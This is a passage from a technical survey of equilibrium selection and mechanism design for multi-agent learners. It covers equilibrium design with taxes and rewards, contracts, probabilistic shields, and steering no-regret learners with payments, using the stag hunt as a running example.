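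With three agents and individual tasks like those in training, SpecMAGIC succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 21% for an earlier method called ACC-MARL. On longer, unfamiliar tasks, SpecMAGIC succeeded 96% of the time and ACC-MARL 4%. ACC-MARL was at some disadvantage because it is designed for full information about the agents' states, and the agents in the test had only partial observations. When the longer tasks also included team requirements, which ACC-MARL cannot handle, SpecMAGIC succeeded 83% of the time.

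SpecMAGIC may offer a way to avoid some of HighNashSearch's computation. An automaton for the combined specification had about 99 states for three agents, 1,789 for five and more than 118,000 for ten. SpecMAGIC never builds this automaton, and its planner explored an average of only 8, 10 and 13 combinations, respectively, before finding a schedule. A similar sampler could propose plans for HighNashSearch to check, but it would need changes because SpecMAGIC looks for a schedule that satisfies every requirement. No such schedule exists at the four-car intersection, so the sampler would have to try different sets of cars that succeed and compare their welfare. SpecMAGIC also does not test whether an agent would do better by ignoring its instructions.

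Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2022 approach for assuming that other agents play rationally. Their method, *SLICR*, uses specifications written in Strategy Logic, which can state whether an agent must choose its strategy before or after its opponent's is fixed. In their example, a ship has to reach a harbour by one of two routes without meeting a pirate, and neither can see the other. No single strategy works against every pirate, because the pirate can wait on whichever route the ship takes, but for each pirate strategy there is a route that works. SLICR therefore learns to infer the opponent's strategy and respond to it. In tests that included a football simulator and a combat game, it improved by up to 90% on a baseline that also models opponents.

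The criticism is valid because HighNashSearch's guarantee limits only what a deviator can gain for itself. A car that leaves the plan through a fault or out of malice may gain nothing and still prevent the other cars from completing their tasks, and the punishment strategies would not protect them. SLICR addresses that danger but does not search for a high-welfare equilibrium. Adalat and colleagues, who train learners on temporal objectives, defend the equilibrium approach by arguing that preparing for every possible behaviour is often too conservative when the other agents have their own goals.

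## Changing the rules so that equilibria meet a logical requirement

HighNashSearch gives each agent a policy, but the agent's owner can replace it if they dislike it. A designer who expects this can instead let the agents choose their own policies, and can change the game so that any equilibrium they reach is acceptable. Researchers in formal verification, which proves whether systems meet their specifications, have developed this approach in the most detail.

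### Rational verification

Verification often treats everything around a system as an opponent, so the system must meet its specification whatever the others do. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) illustrates the drawback with a self-driving car. If all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the best policy is to keep the car locked in a garage.

*Rational verification* replaces this worst case with a milder assumption, that each agent pursues its own goal and their strategies form an equilibrium. Given a game $G$ and a temporal-logic formula φ, there are two questions to ask:

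- Does φ hold in *some* Nash equilibrium of $G$?
- Does φ hold in *every* Nash equilibrium of $G$?

Suppose two hunters repeat the stag hunt forever, and let φ be $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}(\text{both play Stag})$, which means that they hunt stags together infinitely often. Some equilibrium satisfies φ, because always playing Stag is an equilibrium, but not every equilibrium does, because always playing Hare is one too. Whenever some equilibria satisfy φ and others don't, the designer has an equilibrium selection problem.

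Dana Fisman, Orna Kupferman and Yoad Lustig introduced the related problem of *rational synthesis* in 2010, in which the designer constructs equilibrium strategies that satisfy the formula. HighNashSearch does something similar for games with chance, but uses a welfare score instead of a single formula.

Both problems are hard. If the agents' own goals are formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), deciding whether φ holds in some equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially. Solving either problem also doesn't show how to fix a game that has a bad equilibrium.

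### Equilibrium design

*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) proposed a remedy in which the designer changes the agents' payoffs within a limited budget. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) added requirements on welfare.

Their games have no element of chance and go on for ever. Agent $i$ receives an integer payoff $w_i(s)$ in each state $s$ and cares only about its long-run average,

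$$\mathrm{pay}_i = \liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_i(s_t).$$

A *reward scheme* κ adds a non-negative whole number $\kappa_i(s)$ to agent $i$'s payoff in state $s$. The scheme has to fit the budget β:

$$\sum_i\sum_s \kappa_i(s)\le\beta .$$

This sum counts each reward once, however often the agent collects it. The budget therefore limits the total size of the rewards the designer offers, but does little to limit how much the agent eventually collects.

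The *weak* problem is to decide whether some affordable scheme gives the game at least one equilibrium that satisfies φ. The *strong* problem adds the requirement that every equilibrium of the new game satisfy φ. Solving the weak problem may be enough if the designer can also tell the agents which equilibrium to play. Independent learners may settle on any of the equilibria, so the designer needs the strong version for them.

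Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of two robots on a grid three squares wide and two high. Each robot shuttles between two opposite corners, and the shortest route passes through either of the two middle squares. Each move subtracts 1 from a robot's payoff, and reaching the next corner adds 3, so each robot averages 0.5 per move. The robots gain nothing by avoiding each other, so in some equilibria they repeatedly meet in the same middle square. The designer assigns each robot a different middle square and adds a reward of 1 each time the robot reaches a corner through that square. The assigned route now averages 1 per move, and in every equilibrium both robots eventually keep to their assigned routes.

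### How to find a scheme, and how hard it is

Gutierrez and colleagues use punishments, as HighNashSearch does, to test whether a course of play can occur in equilibrium. An agent's *punishment value* in a state is the highest average payoff it can secure from there against the harshest punishment. A course of play is an equilibrium outcome exactly when no agent can deviate at some point to a state where its punishment value is higher than what it earns by not deviating.

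The algorithm guesses a reward scheme and the punishment strategies, then computes the punishment values. It removes every move from which some agent could profitably deviate, and searches the remaining moves for a path that satisfies φ and gives each agent a high enough payoff. In the strong version, it must also check that no path gives every agent a high enough payoff while violating φ.

"Guessing" is a theoretical device, and a real computer would have to search. With $m$ agent-state pairs, $\binom{\beta+m}{\beta}$ schemes fit within a budget of $\beta$. For three agents, 20 states and a budget of 10, that is about 400 billion schemes.

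The difficulty depends on whether the formula is written in LTL or in GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form "if these conditions recur forever, then so do those".

| Problem | LTL | GR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: some equilibrium satisfies φ | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Strong: every equilibrium satisfies φ | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, although the running time may be exponential. Checking a single system against an LTL formula is already PSPACE-complete, so adding several self-interested agents and a budget does not move the problem into a harder class.

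For a problem in NP, a proposed solution is quick to check even if it is hard to find. Here the solution consists of a reward scheme and the punishments. Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP, because even after finding the right scheme, the designer still has to rule out every bad equilibrium. No known algorithm solves the hardest problems in any of these classes in polynomial time. The weak problem with GR(1) is NP-hard even with no budget and a formula that is always true, because deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is already NP-hard.

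These classes look much better than the 2EXPTIME of rational verification, but the two are not directly comparable because the agents here want a high average payoff, which is easier to reason about than an LTL goal. Gutierrez and colleagues expect that efficient software is possible, perhaps as an extension of their equilibrium checker EVE, but their results are purely theoretical.

A reward scheme can satisfy the formula and still leave the agents badly off. In a variant of the grid example, one robot loses 2 per move instead of 1, so its average payoff in equilibrium is −0.5. If payoffs stand for energy, its battery will run out and the equilibrium cannot happen. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore let the designer set a minimum for either the sum of the payoffs or the payoff of the worst-off agent. Adding such a minimum leaves all four entries in the table unchanged.

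The proofs do not match the definition, which applies the minimum to the worst equilibrium. The procedure for the weak version only looks for one equilibrium that satisfies φ and reaches the minimum, and the procedure for the strong version ignores equilibria that fall below it. The strong result still holds if the procedure instead requires every equilibrium to meet both conditions. This change stays within the same complexity classes.

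### A tax on hares

The repeated stag hunt shows what a guarantee over every equilibrium can deliver. Suppose the designer taxes Hare by $t$ per round. Hare is now worth $0.75-t$, and the payoffs for Stag stay the same. (An equal subsidy on Stag would produce the same equilibria, since it only adds $t$ to every payoff, so the example fits the reward schemes above.)

The worst one hunter can do to the other is to play Hare for ever. The other can then get 0 from Stag or $0.75-t$ from Hare, so the punishment value is

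$$v(t)=\max(0,\ 0.75-t)$$

in every round. A course of play is therefore an equilibrium outcome exactly when both hunters average at least $v(t)$.

If $t$ is at most 0.75, playing Hare forever gives each hunter $0.75-t$ per round, which equals $v(t)$, so it remains an equilibrium. With a tax of 0.7, each hunter keeps only 0.05 per round when both could have 1, but neither gains by switching alone.

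If the tax $t$ is above 0.75, a hunter who always plays Hare averages less than 0. Either hunter could secure at least 0 by always playing Stag, so always playing Hare is no longer an equilibrium. The tax also removes every other equilibrium in which the hunters play Stag together only finitely often. In each round after the last time they do so, at least one hunter plays Hare and gets $0.75-t$, while the other gets at most 0. Their long-run averages therefore add up to less than 0, so at least one hunter averages below 0 and would do better by always playing Stag. Always playing Stag together is still an equilibrium, so the tax solves the strong problem for $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}(\text{both play Stag})$.

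However, something can happen infinitely often and still be rare. Suppose the tax is 0.8 and the hunters repeat a cycle in which both play Stag once and then Hare 20 times. Each averages $(1-20\times0.05)/21=0$. If either departs from the cycle, the other plays Hare from then on, and the deviator averages at most 0. The cycle is therefore an equilibrium, and unless the designer returns the tax revenue, it leaves the hunters worse off than the untaxed Hare equilibrium, in which each averaged 0.75.

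A higher tax helps, but slowly. In every equilibrium, the share of rounds in which both play Stag is at least

$$\frac{t-0.75}{t+1.25}.$$

The designer needs a tax of 2.75 to guarantee Stag in half the rounds, and no tax can guarantee it in all of them. A tax also cannot prevent players from choosing Hare for many rounds at the start, because no finite number of rounds affects a long-run average.

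A designer who required a minimum level of welfare would choose a different scheme. Suppose the designer leaves Hare untaxed and promises to pay 1 to any hunter who plays Stag alone. Stag now earns 1 whatever the partner does, so the punishment value rises to 1. Gutierrez and colleagues' agents have finite memory, so play eventually repeats, and a hunter who plays Hare at any point in the repeating part averages less than 1. In every equilibrium, both hunters therefore end up playing Stag forever, and from then on the designer pays nothing. The tax allowed poor cycles to survive because a hunter who broke one could still end up with 0, which the promise prevents.

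### Taxes that depend on history

Rewards and taxes that depend only on the current state and actions cannot always enforce a rule such as "never enter C", because a single violation does not change an agent's long-run average payoff. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) shows how a tax that also depends on earlier play can enforce such a rule.

Each agent has an LTL goal and considers costs only as a second priority, so a tax can influence how an agent achieves its goal but cannot make it give the goal up. A *static* scheme always charges the same tax for a given joint action in a given state. A *dynamic* scheme, much like a reward machine, uses a finite automaton that runs alongside the game, so the tax can depend on what has happened before.

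They prove that dynamic schemes can do strictly more than static ones, using a game with two agents and four states, $s_0$ to $s_3$. Both agents want to visit $s_1$ or $s_2$ infinitely often. The designer wants them never to enter $s_2$ or $s_3$, and would be satisfied if they alternated between $s_0$ and $s_1$ forever. Under any static tax, agents that enter a forbidden state a few times and then avoid both have the same long-run average cost as if they had always avoided them, so some bad equilibria survive. Under the dynamic scheme, the first visit to a forbidden state triggers a heavy tax on both agents in every later round. One agent can always prevent that visit by changing its own strategy without giving up its goal, and the tax gives it a reason to, so every remaining equilibrium avoids both states.

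The same shared penalty would fail in the stag hunt. If one hunter is going to play Hare anyway, the other cannot prevent the penalty by playing Stag, so both hunters always playing Hare remains an equilibrium, however large the penalty. An individual penalty works, such as one that deducts 1.1 in every later round from any hunter who has ever played Hare. That hunter's average payoff is then at most −0.1, while a hunter who always plays Stag averages at least 0. Each hunter therefore does better by always playing Stag, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium outcome is Stag in every round, and neither hunter ever incurs the penalty.

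Hyland and colleagues describe which bad equilibria can be removed with taxes, at least when there are finitely many. Roughly, some agent in each bad equilibrium must have an alternative strategy that doesn't sacrifice its goal and leads to visibly different play. The play must differ because the designer sees only what the agents do, so strategies that produce the same play incur the same tax. The agents' incentives to switch must also not lead any single agent in a circle, since no tax can make an agent prefer a course of play to that same course of play.

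With LTL goals, the weak problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for both static and dynamic taxes. In this model, taxes can remove equilibria that the game would have without costs but can't add new ones, so for the weak problem the designer only needs to make all costs equal. The strong problem is at least as hard, and Hyland and colleagues conjecture that it is harder, but they leave its exact complexity open.

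### Contracts between learners

Learning agents can also change the rules among themselves. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a contracting stage to a Markov game. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between the agents depending on the state and their actions. If the others accept, the contract is binding.

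In the stag hunt, the contract could require a hunter who plays Hare to pay 1 to a partner who plays Stag. A lone stag hunter then gets 1, as with the designer's promise above, but the money comes from the other hunter. Once both have signed, Stag is better than Hare whatever the partner does.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if all agents observe the state fully and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the extended game maximises total reward. The guarantee covers every equilibrium, as in the strong problem, and requires no outside budget. However, someone must enforce the contract, and the guarantee can fail when several agents can propose contracts.

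It also does not ensure a fair division. If the hunters would otherwise play Hare, the proposer can demand a fee of 0.25 from its partner whenever both play Stag. The partner then gets 0.75, the same as it would get without a contract, and the proposer gets 1.25.

A learning agent can judge a contract only if it knows how play under it would go. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first train the agents under randomly drawn contracts, and only then determine which contract the agents propose and accept. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024), covers single-move games as well as simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources.

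### Shields that block or reweight actions

A designer with access to the agents' software can restrict their actions directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang et al., 2023) describes a standard *shield* as a system that stops a learner from taking any action that breaks a safety specification. The paper proposes a shield that makes such actions less likely without forbidding them.

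Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to several learners and propose it as a way to select equilibria. The designer writes a short logic program that gives the probability $P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ is acceptable in state $s$. "Safe" can stand for any requirement, including a social norm. The shield then turns the learner's policy π into

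$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}\ \pi(a\mid s).$$

Suppose a hunter plays Stag half the time, and the shield rates Stag as acceptable with probability 1 and Hare with probability 0.2. The shielded hunter then plays Stag with probability $0.5/0.6\approx0.83$. This is above the 0.75 at which Stag becomes the better choice for its partner, so shielding one hunter can also lead an unshielded partner to play Stag. But if the first hunter's own policy has drifted down to 20% Stag, the same shield raises it to only 56%, which is below that threshold. Chatterji and Acar's training methods counteract such drift by penalising policies that the shield rates as unsafe.

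They tested shields in four games: a stag hunt, a grid version of it, a public goods game, and the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to let a shared pot grow or take the larger share. They report fewer violations and significantly better cooperation, averaged over five training runs. Shielding only some of the agents also made the group's behaviour safer.

The formal guarantee is only that a shielded group is, in expectation, at least as safe as the same group without shields. Single steps can still violate the requirement, but if a shield rates all actions but one as completely unsafe, the agent must take the remaining one.

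The designer also has to choose the right target. One of the example shields pushes hunters towards the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt. With the payoffs used here, that equilibrium is no better for them than playing Hare.

Unlike a well-chosen tax or contract, a shield can leave an agent with an incentive to deviate. A shielded hunter may play Stag even when Hare would give it a higher payoff, and its owner would then gain by switching the shield off. A well-chosen tax would make playing Stag in the hunter's own interest.

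### If every equilibrium is good, does selection still matter?

Equilibrium design rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the designer knows the game exactly. If hares are worth 0.85 but the designer believes they are worth 0.75, a tax of 0.8 leaves the bad equilibrium in place. A larger tax would give a margin for error, but in a game with many states it may be hard to tell which payoffs need that margin.

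The second assumption is that the agents will play an equilibrium at all. The strong version requires every equilibrium to satisfy the formula, so starting points, exploration and noise can influence which one the agents play without doing harm. Gutierrez and colleagues describe the aim as avoiding the system "getting stuck in bad equilibria".

The reply is sound but limited, and the guarantee is stronger than necessary in one respect, because it covers Nash equilibria that rest on threats no agent would carry out as well as the more credible subgame-perfect equilibria. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* studies constraints on both kinds. Non-credible threats are a problem for the weak version, because the one good equilibrium may depend on them.

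But the reply does not show that learners will reach a Nash equilibrium. No-regret learners are guaranteed only to approach the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria, which may include bad outcomes even when every Nash equilibrium is good. Some learners circle a game's only equilibrium without settling on it.

In the stag hunt, the tax works better with learners than the formal guarantee suggests. When the tax is above 0.75, Stag is the better action in a single round whatever the partner does. Always playing Stag is then the only coarse correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, so no-regret learners eventually play Stag in almost every round. The cycle with 20 rounds of Hare persists only among agents who can threaten each other over many rounds. A designer facing simple learners should therefore look for rules that make the good action best whatever the others do, which is a stronger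 condition than removing the bad Nash equilibria.

A smaller tax is often enough to change what learners do. The gradient learners described earlier reached Stag from one eighth of the starting points. A tax of 0.25 raises that share to one half, and a tax of 0.5 raises it to seven eighths. Hare for ever is still an equilibrium in both cases, so the strong problem remains unsolved. A tax above 0.75 does not lower payoffs once the hunters play Stag, since nobody then pays it. With a tax of 0.5, the pairs that still end at Hare keep only 0.25 per hunter per round.

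## Paying learners to move to a chosen equilibrium

The promise to pay any hunter who plays Stag alone ended up costing the designer nothing. A general method uses such promises to steer agents. The designer needs only money and the ability to observe what the agents do, without any power to tax or reprogram them or forbid actions. The method assumes only that each agent's average regret goes to zero, rather than that the agents play a Nash equilibrium.

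### Promises that nobody collects

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first published in 2004) studies an outsider who can influence a game only by promising non-negative payments that depend on what everyone does. The outsider cannot change the rules, fine the players or rule out any action. In the paper's example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and sharing a provider halves its value to each agent. The entries are the payoffs of agent 1 and agent 2.

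| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The game has two equilibria in which one agent chooses fast and the other chooses slow, but it doesn't determine which one the agents will play. The outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now the better choice for agent 1, and slow for agent 2, whatever the other agent does. Agent 1 therefore chooses fast and agent 2 chooses slow, so neither condition for payment is met and the outsider pays nothing.

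An action is *dominant* if it is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, and better in at least one case. A *k-implementation* of an outcome $z$ is a set of promises that makes each agent's part of $z$ dominant and costs at most $k$ when everyone plays $z$. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible cost is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z)\big].$$

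Each term is the most that agent $i$ could gain by unilaterally deviating from $z$. The sum is zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium, so the designer can secure those outcomes with promises alone. Any other outcome requires actual payments in every round. To keep one hunter on Stag and the other on Hare, for example, the designer would have to pay the first 0.75 and the second 0.25 each round. The plan in which three of the four cars succeed also requires repeated payments, because the designer would have to compensate the black car whenever it waited.

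The promises can still be large. To make Stag dominant, the designer must offer a lone stag hunter at least 0.75. Making Hare dominant takes only 0.25, offered to a hunter who plays Hare while the other plays Stag. These amounts are the two losses used in Harsanyi and Selten's test for risk dominance. In the stag hunt, then, the equilibrium that learners already tend towards, Hare, also requires the smaller promise.

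### The steering problem

Monderer and Tennenholtz's agents understand the promises and never choose a dominated action. Learners may not understand the promises and may only adjust to what they earn. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) asked whether payments can still influence such learners in *Steering No-Regret Learners to Optimal Equilibria*, the first version of the paper with the stag-hunt learning paths.

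At the start of each round $t$, the designer sets a payment function $p_i^t$ for every agent, with values between 0 and a cap $P$. Agent $i$ receives its ordinary payoff, which lies between 0 and 1, plus the payment. Zhang and colleagues include the payments in the agent's regret and divide that regret by $P+1$, the most an agent can receive in a round. The designer knows the game and a bound $R(T)$ on every agent's regret, where $R(T)/T$ goes to zero, but nothing else about how the agents learn.

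Let $d$ be the target, a Nash equilibrium in which each agent has one definite strategy. Steering succeeds if it meets two demands as the number of rounds $T$ grows:

- *Payments*: the average payment per round to each agent goes to 0.
- *Play*: the share of rounds in which the agents play the target goes to 1.

Without the requirement on payments, the problem would be trivial. The designer could choose any outcome and pay each agent 2 whenever it played its part, and every other action would earn the agent less. This would cost 2 per agent per round forever.

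### Why no fixed budget is enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on the designer's total payments is enough to steer all no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium. Their proof uses a game in which two agents each choose A or B. Each gets 0.5 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. The designer wants both to choose B and can spend at most $M$ in total.

Suppose the agents see each round's payment functions before they move. They can resist the designer as follows:

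1. For the first $M^2$ rounds, they play any equilibrium of the game with that round's payments included. Each is then playing a best response, so neither builds up any regret.
2. After that, they both play A whenever this is an equilibrium of the game with payments.
3. If it is not, some agent would gain by switching to B alone. A lone B earns nothing in the original game, so the designer must be offering that agent more than 0.5. The agents play the combination that triggers the offer and take the money.

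The last case can arise fewer than $2M$ times before the money runs out. Each occurrence adds at most 1 to an agent's regret, so total regret stays below $2M$. This is always less than $2\sqrt T$ because these rounds come after round $M^2$. The agents therefore count as no-regret learners, yet they play A in all but about $M^2+2M$ rounds. With a budget of 100, they play A in all but about 10,200 rounds, however long the game lasts.

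These agents are unusual and seem built only to use up the designer's money. Ordinary learners can be much easier to move. In the stag hunt, gradient learners need payments only until their probabilities of playing Stag add up to more than 1.5. They then reach Stag on their own, so a fixed sum is enough. But a designer who relies on this has to know how the agents learn. To cover every no-regret learner, the designer must accept total payments that keep growing, though more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average payment per round vanishes. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), a follow-up, makes the same point about average payments.

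### A scheme for games with a single move

For a game given by one payoff table, a simple rule meets both demands. Pay each agent a small bonus α for playing its target action, plus 1 if anyone else has left the target:

$$p_i(a) = \begin{cases}\alpha + \mathbf 1[a_{-i}\neq d_{-i}] & \text{if } a_i = d_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the stag hunt, with joint Stag as the target, a hunter's payoffs become:

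| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1 + α | 1 + α |
| Hare | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Stag now beats Hare whatever the other hunter does. When both play Stag, the designer pays each of them only α.

In any game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the rule makes the target action $d_i$ better than any other action by at least $\alpha$, whatever the other players do. If they all play their target actions, $d_i$ is already a best response because $d$ is an equilibrium, and the bonus puts it ahead by at least $\alpha$. If any of them plays something else, $d_i$ earns at least $1+\alpha$, while any other action earns at most 1.

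Some games need the bonus, though the stag hunt does not. Suppose agent 1 earns 0.5 from every action as long as agent 2 plays its target action, while agent 2's payoff depends heavily on agent 1's action. Without a bonus, agent 1 could choose any action forever and have no regret.

### How fast the payments fall

The guarantee follows from the margin α by a short proof. Let $\delta_j$ be the average share of rounds in which agent $j$ is off target.

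Each of those rounds costs agent $j$ at least α compared with always playing its target action, so it falls short by at least $\alpha\,\delta_j T$ in total. Its regret bound limits this shortfall to $(P+1)R(T)$. The largest payment is $1+\alpha$, so if α is at most 1, $P+1$ is at most 3. Hence

$$\delta_j \le \frac{3R(T)}{\alpha T}, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j \le \frac{3nR(T)}{\alpha T} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}, \qquad\text{where } \varepsilon = \frac{4nR(T)}{T}.$$

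(Here ε is a measure of average regret, unrelated to the tolerance in an ε-Nash equilibrium.) An agent collects at most α in every round, plus 1 in rounds when someone else is off target. Its average payment is therefore at most

$$\alpha + \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

A larger bonus moves the agents to the target faster but costs more once they are there. The sum is smallest at $\alpha=\sqrt\varepsilon$, where it equals $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. With that bonus, the agents are off target in at most a fraction $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of rounds. Both quantities go to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, as steering requires.

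Many standard learners have regret on the order of $\sqrt T$. For two agents with $R(T)=\sqrt T$, ε is $8/\sqrt T$, and the bounds are as follows.

| Rounds | Average payment per agent | Share of rounds off target | Total paid per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.18 | 0.09 | 179,000 |
| 100 million | 0.057 | 0.028 | 5.7 million |

Halving the average payment takes 16 times as many rounds, and the total keeps rising. But this bound is for the worst game and the worst learners, and the stag hunt has a lower one. There, Stag is ahead by 0.25 even with no bonus. With α set to 0, the same argument limits each hunter's average payment to $8/\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, that is 0.008 per round, less than a twentieth of the general bound, and at most 8,000 in total per hunter.

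Equilibrium design left open whether learners would reach a good equilibrium. Here, vanishing regret is enough for them to reach it, because the target action is best in every round.

### Games with many moves

In most games of interest, agents act several times, see only part of what has happened and plan ahead. Game theorists describe these as *extensive-form games*, which are trees of possible courses of play. A strategy gives the probability of each action at every point where the agent might act.

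Zhang and colleagues' scheme for such games has three parts. Write $x_i$ for agent $i$'s strategy and $x_{-i}$ for the others' strategies. The payment is

$$\underbrace{\alpha\, d_i^{\top} x_i}_{\text{bonus}} + \underbrace{u_i(x_i, d_{-i}) - u_i(x_i, x_{-i})}_{\text{compensation}} - \underbrace{\min_{x'_i}\big[u_i(x'_i, d_{-i}) - u_i(x'_i, x_{-i})\big]}_{\text{correction}} .$$

The *bonus* grows with how closely the agent follows its target strategy. The *compensation* is the difference between what the agent would have earned if the others had played their target strategies $d_{-i}$ and what it actually earned. The ordinary payoff $u_i(x_i,x_{-i})$ plus the compensation equals $u_i(x_i,d_{-i})$, so the agent learns as if its partners were already playing the equilibrium. The target strategy is a best response to such partners, and the bonus makes it the only best response.

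The compensation can be negative, because an agent sometimes benefits when others leave the target. The designer cannot collect fines, so the *correction* raises the payment by just enough to keep it from going below zero. The correction is the same for all of the agent's own strategies, so it does not affect which of them is best.

In the stag hunt with Stag as the target, the correction is zero. If the partner plays Stag with probability $q$, the compensation for playing Stag is $1-q$, which is what the simpler rule pays on average. Now suppose the designer wants both hunters to play Hare, but one hunter's partner plays Stag. Before the correction, that hunter's compensation would be −1 for Stag and 0 for Hare. The correction adds 1 to both, so the hunter receives nothing for Stag and a reward of 1 for Hare, rather than a fine for Stag.

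Zhang and colleagues prove that the average payment is at most $3|Z|\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $|Z|$ is the number of ways the game can end. That factor makes the bound weak for all but tiny games. With two agents, regret of $\sqrt T$ and 1,000 possible endings, the bound falls to 0.1 only after about $5\times10^{19}$ rounds. The theorem therefore shows that steering eventually works, but experiments are needed to show whether it works in a useful time.

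The scheme also needs *full feedback*, meaning that the designer sees the agents' whole strategies, including what they would have done in situations that never arose. A designer who sees only what happens in the game needs a different scheme with larger promised payments.

### Targets that need advice

The targets so far give each agent a definite strategy, but some designers will want agents to randomise. In the two-provider game, such a target always gives one agent 6 and the other 4. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention the mixed equilibrium as a fairer target. Each agent then picks the fast provider with probability 0.8 and earns 3.6 on average, which is less than the 4 that the worse-off agent gets when they split up. A coin toss to decide who goes to the fast provider would be just as fair and give each agent 5 on average.

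Zhang and colleagues prove that payments alone cannot always bring learners to a mixed equilibrium. In a small meeting game, for example, two agents each choose Left or Right, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. It is an equilibrium for each agent to choose by tossing its own fair coin, but they then mismatch half the time.

Suppose the agents see the payments in advance and play a match whenever one is an equilibrium of the game with payments. They then mismatch only in rounds when the designer offers someone more than 1 to leave Left-Left and someone more than 1 to leave Right-Right. In those rounds, the agents can draw their actions from an equilibrium of the game with payments in which every mismatch costs the designer more than 1. To get mismatches in half of all rounds, the designer must pay more than 0.5 per round on average, indefinitely. The two demands of steering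 therefore conflict even though the agents' regret vanishes.

The designer can remove the obstacle with *advice*, sending the agents private recommendations as in a correlated equilibrium. "Do as recommended" is a definite strategy in this enlarged game, so the designer can steer the agents towards it with the payments already described. In the two-provider game, the designer tosses the coin and tells one agent to go fast and the other slow. If the other agent obeys, obeying earns an agent 6 instead of 2 when it is told to go fast, and 4 instead of 3 when it is told to go slow.

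Steering with advice, however, requires the learners to meet a stronger condition. Their regret must vanish against every rule for acting on the recommendations. A learner could ignore the recommendations indefinitely and still have low ordinary regret.

The same idea also applies when the agents have private information or the designer knows something they don't. In a *Bayes-correlated equilibrium*, the designer's recommendations can depend on the true state of the world, and no agent gains by disobeying, given what it knows and what the designer has told it. Zhang and colleagues show that payments and advice together can steer learners to any such equilibrium. In the basic version of their method, the designer computes the target equilibrium beforehand, but another version computes it while steering.

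Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this approach in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*. Two agents repeatedly decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good, and a designer who does know sends them public signals. For some targets that are not equilibria, signals combined with vanishing payments fail, and the designer has to keep paying at least a fixed amount per round. This agrees with Monderer and Tennenholtz's price formula, under which only equilibria cost nothing to implement. Yorulmaz and colleagues also found that if the designer provides information just once, before the repeated game begins, the learners start from a better position and approach the target faster by a constant factor.

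### Steering in simulated games

Zhang and colleagues tested steering on four standard games:

- *Kuhn poker*: a very small poker game, here with three players.
- *Sheriff*: a smuggler decides whether to load an illegal item and can offer bribes over two rounds of bargaining, then a sheriff decides whether to inspect the cargo.
- *Battleship*: two players place ships on two-by-two grids and fire two shots each.
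- *Ridesharing*: two drivers compete for passengers on a small road network, and neither is paid if both reach a passenger at the same time.

Each agent learned with CFR+, a regret-minimising algorithm developed for solving poker. The designer computed the best equilibrium beforehand, which in three of the games meant the one with the highest social welfare. The fourth game, Kuhn poker, is zero-sum, so its total payoff never changes, and the designer instead chose the equilibrium with the highest payoff for player 1. The tests covered up to seven kinds of equilibrium per game, which differ in what the designer can tell the agents and when an agent can decide to disobey.

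The agents played ten rounds without payments before steering began. The designer used a scheme that requires observing only the course of play. It pays every agent a small bonus if all comply. If any agent does not comply, it pays a larger amount $P$ to those that did. Zhang and colleagues set $P$ to 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the range of payoffs in the game.

Steering moved the learners towards the best outcome in every game and for every kind of equilibrium. Larger values of $P$ moved them faster but required higher payments along the way. In most cases, a $P$ of 8 or less was enough for the learners to reach the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds, which is far better than the theoretical guarantee.

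The stag hunt experiments used other learners, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have earned more. Payments redirected learners that would otherwise have reached the worst equilibrium towards the best one. Some agents first moved further from the target, because it became attractive to them only after their partners had moved towards it.

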